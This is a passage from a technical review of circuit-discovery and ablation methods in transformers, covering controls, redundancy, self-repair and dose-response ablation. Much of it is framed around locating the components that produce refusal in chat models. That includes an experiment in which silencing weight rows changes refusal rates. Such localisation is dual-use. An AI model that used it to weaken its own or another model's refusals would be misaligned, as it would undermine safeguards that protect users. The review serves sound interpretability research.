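Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used this control. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial prompts made mostly of repeated letters. They then ablated those heads on a task in ordinary language, judging which of two statements had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

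The type of component matters too. MLP layers were only about 4% of the components in one model that Li and Subramani studied, but up to 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of heads, and a head does far less of the model's computation than a whole MLP layer. Li and Subramani matched their random sets to the circuit by type as well as size, and drew them from outside the circuit. This is difficult when a circuit contains most of the model's MLP layers, leaving few to draw from. That was probably true of some of their Gemma 2 circuits, in which over 90% of the components were MLP layers.

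Causing more damage than a random set when ablated also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Ablating most of Li and Subramani's circuits did more damage than ablating their controls. But with one search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

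Li and Subramani calculate necessity by subtracting the control's damage from the circuit's. This can be misleading for a diffuse behaviour. Suppose a researcher names the top 300 of the 620 components in the earlier example. Those 300 supply 5.8 of the gap of 9, so N is 64%. A random 300 from the remaining 320 supply 3, or 33%. Subtraction leaves 31%, although the control's 33% is refusal signal and not a side effect of the ablation. Running the random set on unrelated tasks, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do with circuits, would help to distinguish refusal signal from side effects.

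Random sets of connections can be much too easy to beat. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to find circuits and tested it on seven behaviours not used in training. Random sets of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also beat 100 random sets. But if a random set contains 3% of the connections, it will include all of any given chain of three connections only about once in 37,000 draws, so almost any connected circuit would pass this test.

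A harder control compares the circuit with random circuits that are built from complete paths between the input and the output and can be larger than the circuit itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) used this control. The published circuits for the indirect-object task and for completing a year (the "greater-than" task) were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller models were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

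In Shi and colleagues' removal tests on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with values from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. One plausible reason is that a model with every activation taken from one prompt is running normally on that prompt, whereas a partly replaced model mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, particularly with this kind of replacement.

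### Failures hidden by the average

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit is an average over many sentences. Miller and colleagues scored sentences individually and found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because of tiny denominators. If some scores are far too high and others far too low, the average can look good even when the circuit matches the model on few individual sentences.

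uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the worst cases. They took circuits for the indirect-object, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, and combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones to get a million pairs for each. For every pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two give every token the same probability and grows as they differ.

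| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the indirect-object circuit's worst failures were on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, which are ordinary sentences for the task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when the original prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit had no comparable failures, and its top prediction still matched the model's in its ten worst cases.

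The test is harsher than the ones the circuits' discoverers used, because it pairs each prompt with corrupted prompts that may differ in every detail. Some of the divergence therefore comes from the replacement. Even so, the romantic sentences point to something specific that the circuit lacks, which a low average score would not.

Finding such cases takes many prompts. A random set of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of the worst 1%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 random samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. For refusal, even a sample this large covers only the kinds of request in the test set.

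Shi and colleagues' stricter tests also compare scores prompt by prompt. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining components' scores are statistically related to the full model's. If they are, those components contain information that matters for the task, so this test comes closest to measuring completeness.

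Shi and colleagues applied these two tests and a minimality test to six circuits. The two circuits in models compiled from programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences, in a small model, passed independence and minimality. The documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none of the tests. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, or 50% from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Both of these circuits contained unnecessary parts and still left out information the model used.

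### Different circuits from the same task

The choice of prompts may affect which circuit a search finds, as well as the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the words in the prompts were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again. The model then has to produce the target word. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data, and added a control condition with words from all four. To rule out other differences, they used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

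These circuits are good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the band where the search found it. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.44%.

The circuits had surprisingly few connections in common, though. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and circuits from the same band, found with fresh prompts, overlapped by only 0.39. Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect on which connections the search picked, but most of the variation occurred even when the frequency band stayed the same.

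The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, the common core, and added those found in only one band. This helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuits. The researchers call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised for rare or common words but work much the same on both.

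To check that the method could detect real specialisation, small models were trained to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the parts found for one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same split between structure and function as the copying task.

The result also depended on the replacement value. With resampling, connections from a band had a small advantage on that band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. The advantage wasn't significant with averages and disappeared with zeros, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that resampling created it. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, with little room for an advantage to appear.

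They conclude that nobody should treat a single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism. They recommend testing each circuit on every condition, scoring connections individually, and keeping what most of at least three searches find. Their results cover one family of models and one mild kind of variation. When the prompts differed more, Rai and colleagues' circuits often failed to carry over in at least one direction. A list of refusal components from a single search therefore needs to be compared with the results of another search and tested on other kinds of request.

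### Scoring the answer

The output measure determines what counts as the behaviour. Khadka replaces the usual scores with

1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, and KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. This registers any change in the predictions. If a circuit opens its refusals with "Unfortunately" where the model would use "Sorry", Khadka's score falls, but the refusal log-odds stays the same as long as both words are on the list of refusal openings. The log-odds suits the question of whether a model refuses, and the KL score suits the question of whether the circuit reproduces everything the model does at that position.

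The first-token log-odds can also misrepresent whether the model refuses. "I" can begin "I'm sorry" or "I'd be happy to help", so a list of refusal tokens that includes it counts some compliant openings as refusals. If a large ablation makes the model produce nonsense, the refusal tokens lose probability and the log-odds falls, just as it would if the model had started to comply.

Reading the whole answer avoids this problem but requires a way to label the answer as a refusal or not. Matching stock refusal phrases is quick but makes predictable mistakes. Matching on "cannot" flags a helpful answer that says the benefits of exercise "cannot be overstated", and matching on "I can't" flags "I can't sort the list because you didn't include it". Phrase matching also misses refusals phrased in unusual words.

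Trained classifiers handle wording better, but one that judges safety, such as Llama Guard 2, may label a garbled answer as safe even though it isn't a refusal. Human readers can tell garbled answers from refusals but are too slow to label every answer in a large set of ablations.

Constant labelling errors do less harm to F and N than one might expect. Suppose a labeller counts a share a of compliant answers as refusals and misses a share b of real refusals. A true refusal rate r then appears as

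a + (1 − a − b)r

F and N are ratios of differences between such rates. Subtracting one rate from another removes a, and taking the ratio cancels the factor (1 − a − b). The scores get noisier because the differences are smaller, but they aren't biased.

Ablation changes the kind of text a model writes, and therefore the labelling errors. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests normally and 2% when every component is corrupted, and complies with the rest. With the circuit ablated, it refuses 50%, complies with 30% and produces nonsense for 20%. Counting only explicit refusals gives an N of 50%, while counting every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal gives 29%. Both labels are correct by their own definitions, so researchers need to read a sample of answers from every run, including the ablated ones, to notice the problem.

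### What a completeness claim has to state

A reader who learns that 20 components account for 33% of a model's refusals can't check the figure without knowing:

- which model and which components or connections it refers to, and whether anything outside the circuit, such as the MLP layers, kept running during the test
- the reference value, and for averages or resampled outputs, which prompts they came from and how many
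- whether the ablation replaced whole outputs or single connections, and at which token positions
- which prompts the researchers used to find the circuit, which others they used to test it, and how much the score varied between single prompts and between repeated searches
- how they measured refusal, and if they labelled full answers, how often the labels were wrong in each run
- the raw scores of all four runs behind F and N
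- how random sets matched by size, layer and type did on the same prompts, and what the ablations did to unrelated tasks.

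## Redundant parts that a faithful circuit can miss

The six heads in Llama 2 could trigger refusal but weren't necessary for it, which is what a researcher should expect if the model has several routes to refusal and any one of them is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyses such cases as logic gates. Two components, A and B, feed into a third, and there are three simple ways they can combine:

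- AND: the third component responds only if both A and B are active.
- OR: either A or B is enough, and having both adds nothing.
- Additive: A and B each contribute their own amount.

The paper builds each gate in a one-layer toy transformer, with two attention heads as A and B. Each head outputs 1 when active, except that B outputs 1.5 in the additive gate. If x is the sum of their outputs, the AND gate computes max(0, x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), and the additive gate outputs x.

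| Active heads | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can look for A and B by patching in either direction: corrupting one head in the clean run and looking for a fall from the top row, or restoring one head in the corrupted run and looking for a rise from the bottom row. Corrupting B and restoring A both leave A active and B inactive, so these two tests produce the same output and differ only in what the researcher compares it with. That difference decides what they find:

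| Gate | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Additive | −1 | −1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

Corrupting one head at a time reveals both inputs to the AND gate but neither input to the OR gate. Restoring one head at a time does the reverse, and both methods reveal the additive gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect real transformers to have AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads work in parallel. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while restoring finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved output already reflects everything before it.

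### Which searches find which parts

Most circuit searches only corrupt, so OR gates are their weak point. How much of an OR gate they recover depends on the method.

A greedy search corrupts connections one after another and leaves each one corrupted if the output hardly changes. In the toy OR gate, corrupting A doesn't change the output, so the search discards A. B is now the only active head, so corrupting it takes the output from 1 to 0, and the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

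Attribution patching estimates each component's effect while all the others are active. When both heads are on, x is 2, where the OR function is flat, so both heads score zero and the search misses them.

Other methods train a mask that keeps as few connections as possible while preserving the output. One half of the OR gate is enough to preserve the output, so the size penalty removes the other half. Which half remains depends on the mask's starting values.

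| Search method | AND, corrupting | OR, corrupting | AND, restoring | OR, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | both halves | one | one | both halves |
| Attribution patching | both halves | none | none | both halves |
| Trained mask | both halves | one | one | both halves |

The smallest fully faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and additive connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and additive connection but only one from each AND gate. A search that optimises for small size and only one of these properties will therefore miss some connections.

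To fix this, the paper runs each search in both directions and combines the results. It classifies connections that only the corrupting search finds as AND, those that only the restoring search finds as OR, and those that both find as additive. The two searches need to return about the same number of connections. If the restoring search returns far fewer, it will miss many additive connections, which will then look like AND connections.

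The researchers tested this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by a corrupting search. The difference was largest for attribution patching, as expected from the analysis, because that method misses OR gates entirely. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With trained masks of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the average distance between the circuits from two runs shrank by about 90 connections.

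Faithfulness hardly changed, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it difficult to show an advantage over existing methods. But faithfulness is the wrong score for detecting the improvement, because a second connection into an OR gate adds nothing when the circuit runs alone.

The gates that a greedy search found in the indirect-object circuit are somewhat interpretable. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. In one, a head that continues repeated patterns took input from a head that detects repeated names and another that attends to the previous token. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function. Additive gates contributed most to the output.

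The sorting is rough, though. The greedy search returned nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the other two methods returned far fewer OR connections. Many real pairs probably also fall between the types. If A and B each add 1 alone but only 1.4 together, corrupting either one lowers the total by 0.4, while restoring either one alone raises it by 1. The search's cut-off then determines whether the pair counts as OR or additive.

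### What a difference between F and N means

The same reasoning gives a quick check on any circuit. Let G be the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, a the rise from the corrupted score when only the circuit works, and b the rise when only the complement works. The faithfulness and necessity formulas become

F = a/G

N = (G − b)/G

and the difference between them is

F − N = (a + b − G)/G

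If the contributions of the circuit and its complement add, a + b equals G, so F equals N. If the two can each do some of the same work, a + b is more than G, and F is above N. If they depend on each other, a + b is less than G, and F is below N. For a circuit that names only head A in the toy model, F and N are both 40% in the additive gate. In the OR gate, F is 100% and N is 0%, and in the AND gate, F is 0% and N is 100%.

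An F well above N therefore suggests redundancy outside the circuit, and an F well below N suggests that the circuit depends on parts it leaves out. The sycophancy circuit is a clear case of dependence, because its F was far below its N.

Equal scores are less informative, because redundancy and dependence can cancel. If the circuit includes one half of an AND gate and one half of an OR gate, and the two gates matter equally, F and N are both 50%. The check also can't detect redundancy between two components that are both in the circuit.

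The outcome measure also affects whether components look redundant. In the earlier example of 620 components, the refusal log-odds is −4 with everything corrupted and +5 in the full model. Suppose the components are split into two halves, each with 10 strong and 300 weak ones. Each half adds 4.5, so either half alone brings the log-odds to +0.5. Measured in log-odds, F and N are both 50% for either half, which correctly suggests that contributions add. But if the model always takes the likelier opening, it refuses with either half alone. Measured in refusal rates, F is then 100% and N is 0%, as in an OR gate.

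The model in this example has more refusal signal than it needs to get above zero, even though no component duplicates another. If F and N are calculated from refusal rates, a difference between them may therefore come from surplus signal rather than redundant parts. Researchers testing for redundancy should calculate F and N from the log-odds instead.

### The subset test on an OR gate

F − N may reveal that something outside the circuit duplicates part of it, but not which part. Wang and colleagues' subset test can narrow this down. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two OR gates, (A or B) + (D or E), and the named circuit consists of A, D and E. The circuit scores 2, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful although it lacks B. The test ablates a subset K in both the circuit and the model:

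| Ablated subset K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D and E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D and E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 whenever K includes A and 0 otherwise, so the missing path must run parallel to A.

Larger OR gates are harder to expose. If three heads can each do a job and the circuit names two of them, ablating one named head changes nothing, because the other still works in both runs. The third head is revealed only if K contains both named heads. A random subset includes each head with a probability of one half, so it has a 25% chance of containing both, and would have about a 3% chance of containing all five if the circuit named five. Self-repair adds to the difficulty in real models, because a path that appears after an ablation may have been inactive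 before it.

### More than one sufficient circuit

Redundancy also helps explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning often has to choose between connections that are each dispensable on their own, and that small differences between prompts can change which ones it removes.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives by penalising the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name 100% of the time. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. On other common test tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies of 91% to 100%.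 Across 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them.

Comparing F with N would not have revealed the second circuit. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, so that circuit looked necessary as well as sufficient. Yet 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Accuracy most likely fell because both circuits depend on some of the 96 connections they share. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of those reached 87%. Low overlap can therefore exaggerate how different two circuits are if the few connections they share account for most of their accuracy.

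Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Someone who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. When the researchers split the task by word order and banned all three connections, the search still found small circuits that worked well for each order. On the two orders together, circuits without the three connections averaged only 52%. So the model has other ways to do each part of the task, but the search didn't find one that covers the whole task.

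*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general relation between faithful circuits and blocking sets, the sets of components that can disable them. A blocking set contains at least one component from every faithful circuit. In the OR gate, A alone and B alone are both faithful, and the smallest blocking set is A and B together. In the AND gate, the only faithful circuit is A and B together, and either head alone is a blocking set. Ablating a whole faithful circuit is therefore certain to remove the behaviour only if every other faithful circuit shares a component with it.

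Finding the smallest blocking set is computationally hard in general. The proof also assumes that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, which may not hold in models with components that oppose the behaviour.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether separate sets of neurons can each be sufficient even when effects mostly add. The models answered questions that required two facts, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the outputs of 12 selected neurons with their outputs on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step ("France"). In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Yavuz tested the replacement on all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in every case.

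Changing the preferred answer rarely required the full group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. But only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. Subsets had roughly 80% of the effect predicted from their neurons' individual effects, so the neurons' effects overlapped somewhat but were far from behaving like an OR gate.

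Much of this apparent redundancy therefore seems to be surplus. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's original answer had a small lead, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead. We would expect this if a subset only has to push the score past a threshold. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after looking at one model's results, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed on new cases.

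### Different weights that install the same refusal

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar non-uniqueness in refusal itself. The study worked with rows of a model's attention and MLP weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output, and setting the row to zero makes that number zero. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows.

They first compared seven ways of ranking rows on ordinary text prediction, in five models without chat training. Three simple rankings used random order, weight size and average activation. Wanda, a method from research on shrinking models, combines the size of the weights with the size of their inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score, dividing it among components layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path from zero to the actual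 input. The seventh ranking combined LRP and IG.

If a ranking is valid, removing its lowest-ranked rows should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues measured the harm as perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also checked how stable each ranking was, by comparing the version based on 8 text samples with the one based on 128. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of about 11 before any removal, the results were:

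| Ranking | Stability (1 = identical order) | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. They change little between samples because they depend mostly on the weights and the general size of activations, neither of which shows how much a row matters to the output. Agreement between repeated searches therefore can't replace a test of what the selected parts do.

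To study refusal, the researchers used four instruction-tuned models and five kinds of harmful request: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal. They ranked rows by their effect on a refusal score for harmful requests compared with matched harmless ones, then silenced top-ranked rows that worked against refusal. They tested LRP, IG and random order in all four models, but average activation and the combined ranking only in Llama-3.1-8B.

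In that model, refusal of hateful requests rose from 49% to 82% with LRP and 84% with IG, while refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed below 2%. The average-activation ranking was stable but lowered refusal of hateful requests to 12%.

As a control, the researchers silenced random sets of rows matched by layer. Silencing the rows chosen by LRP gave refusal rates of 50% to 93%, depending on the type of request, while the random sets averaged 0.3% to 27%. This is a strong result, but they ran the control only for LRP in Llama-3.1-8B.

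LRP and IG chose largely different rows. Across all four models and five kinds of request, the rows in both methods' top 1% made up 3.0% to 5.9% of the rows in either, compared with about 0.5% for LRP and a random set. Since the two methods' lists are equally long, each shares about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. The researchers didn't always silence exactly 1% of rows. For hateful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, they silenced 2% with LRP and 0.5% with IG.

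Eswar and colleagues claim that their selected rows are sufficient, because silencing them raises refusal, and specific, because silencing random rows in the same layers doesn't have the same effect. They don't claim that the rows are necessary, since a mostly different set can produce a similar rise. They add that treating a list of top-ranked rows as the mechanism requires evidence of necessity, which their test doesn't provide.

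"Specific" here refers to the choice of rows, and the edits had side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered the model's accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, from 51%. Because the silenced rows worked against refusal, the experiment shows what suppressed refusal, which may not be what produces the refusals the model already gives.

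The researchers conclude that refusal occupies a "redundant subspace", in which many different edits are enough to produce it. But they measured refusal rates, so a surplus of rows that each suppress refusal slightly could produce the same result. Silencing any large enough group of these rows could make the model refuse, even if no two rows do the same job. Comparing the refusal log-odds after silencing the LRP rows, the IG rows and both sets together would help to separate the two explanations. If the rows are redundant, silencing both sets should have little more effect than silencing either one. If their effects add, the combined change should be close to the sum of the two separate changes, after allowing for the rows the sets share.

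## Self-repair: how later components hide the effect of an ablation

When researchers ablate one half of an OR gate, the other half keeps doing what it did before. In real models, however, components after the ablated one often change their own output, which restores part of the lost effect. This is called self-repair, and it makes a component look less important under ablation than it was in the unmodified model.

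Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the gap between two effects:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the right next token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage because later components contributed 0.3 less to the logit without the head.

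The measure suits components near the end of the model. An early head may work almost entirely through later components, so the gap between the two effects mostly reflects how much ablating the head disrupts those components, and this disruption can hide any repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, backup heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

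McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, an effect they named after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

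They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it by less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

According to Rushing and Nanda, McDougall and colleagues explained part of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small in 2023. One late head lowers the logit of the token the model is about to predict, which they called copy suppression. Ablating the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress, so the correct name's logit falls less than expected. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked both backup heads and copy suppression in Pythia-410M while removing ten retrieval heads one at a time (these heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt). The net contribution of the backup heads grew, and copy suppression shrank almost to nothing.

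Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text and when a single head is ablated. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, ablated each head in turn, and repeated the test in other model families. To avoid measuring noise, they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

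The amount of self-repair varied from token to token, ranging between almost none and more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, the model predicted the right token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted what the ablation would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

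### Rescaling and erasing

Rushing and Nanda did find two mechanisms behind part of it. One came to light because the model compensated even for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, which have no heads or MLP layers after them. The only thing left to react is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the normalisation divides by a smaller factor S′ and amplifies everything that remains:

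change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, including 0.5 from the head, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a thirtieth of that. If a component has a large output but adds very little to this logit, ablating it could even raise the logit, which would make the component appear to work against the right token.

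When one head of Pythia-160M was ablated, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tested tokens if the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% if it was replaced with an average and 100% if it was replaced with zeros. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had supported that token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure rough. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which may have raised the average. Elsewhere they describe the same 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

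McGrath and colleagues had seen the other mechanism in whole MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though the head's direct effect was 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped subtracting.

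A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But it isn't always the same neuron. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

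### Ablations as doses

A single ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switched on because of the loss or had been responding to the ablated component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by gradually changing a component's signal.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it got right, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The verdict margin is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

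Much of the verdict depended on one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on two each in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The paper calls these neurons the core. When the researchers replaced the core's output with its output on the partner statement, the margin summed over both statements fell by between 53% and 57%.

Giving every component its output from the partner statement would reverse the verdict and lower the margin by 200%. With that as the floor, the core's N is 26% to 28%, rather than 53% to 57%. That is still remarkably high for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands.

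The dose λ measures how much of its normal signal the core still carries. If a neuron's output is a on the statement, a′ on its partner and m halfway between, then replacing the output with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 is the normal state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

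| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (halfway) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 4.5 (average over many statements) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling don't let the researcher choose the dose. Zero ablation, which is supposed to remove the neuron's signal, more than reverses it on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 in this example. In the real models its dose averaged about 0, but reached values as large as 5.1 on pairs where the neuron's two outputs were similar. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false.

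Ahmad and colleagues did choose it. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict, by replacing that unit's output with its output on the partner statement and seeing how far the margin fell. They dosed the core in the partner run as well, so that both runs were in the same state. Call the contribution E. Between the doses +1 and −1, it roughly follows a straight line:

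E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on, and the paper calls it a relay. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

One neuron in Mistral's layer 31 has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. The line gives contributions of −0.79 in the normal model, −0.39 with the core's signal removed and about 0 with the signal reversed. The neuron pushes against the core at every dose, which helps the right answer once the core pushes towards the wrong one. A researcher who saw only the first and last contributions might mistake this for self-repair. A Gemma neuron's contribution, added up over both statements of a pair, changed sign, from −2.1 in the normal model to +1.1 with the core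 reversed.

### How well the law holds

The researchers picked the later units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions within the outputs of heads and MLP layers. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

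The 68 units respond to the core. To test whether the response is linear, the researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the new ones better, and so did a curve. The response is therefore smooth and nearly linear. Beyond full reversal it levels off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines.

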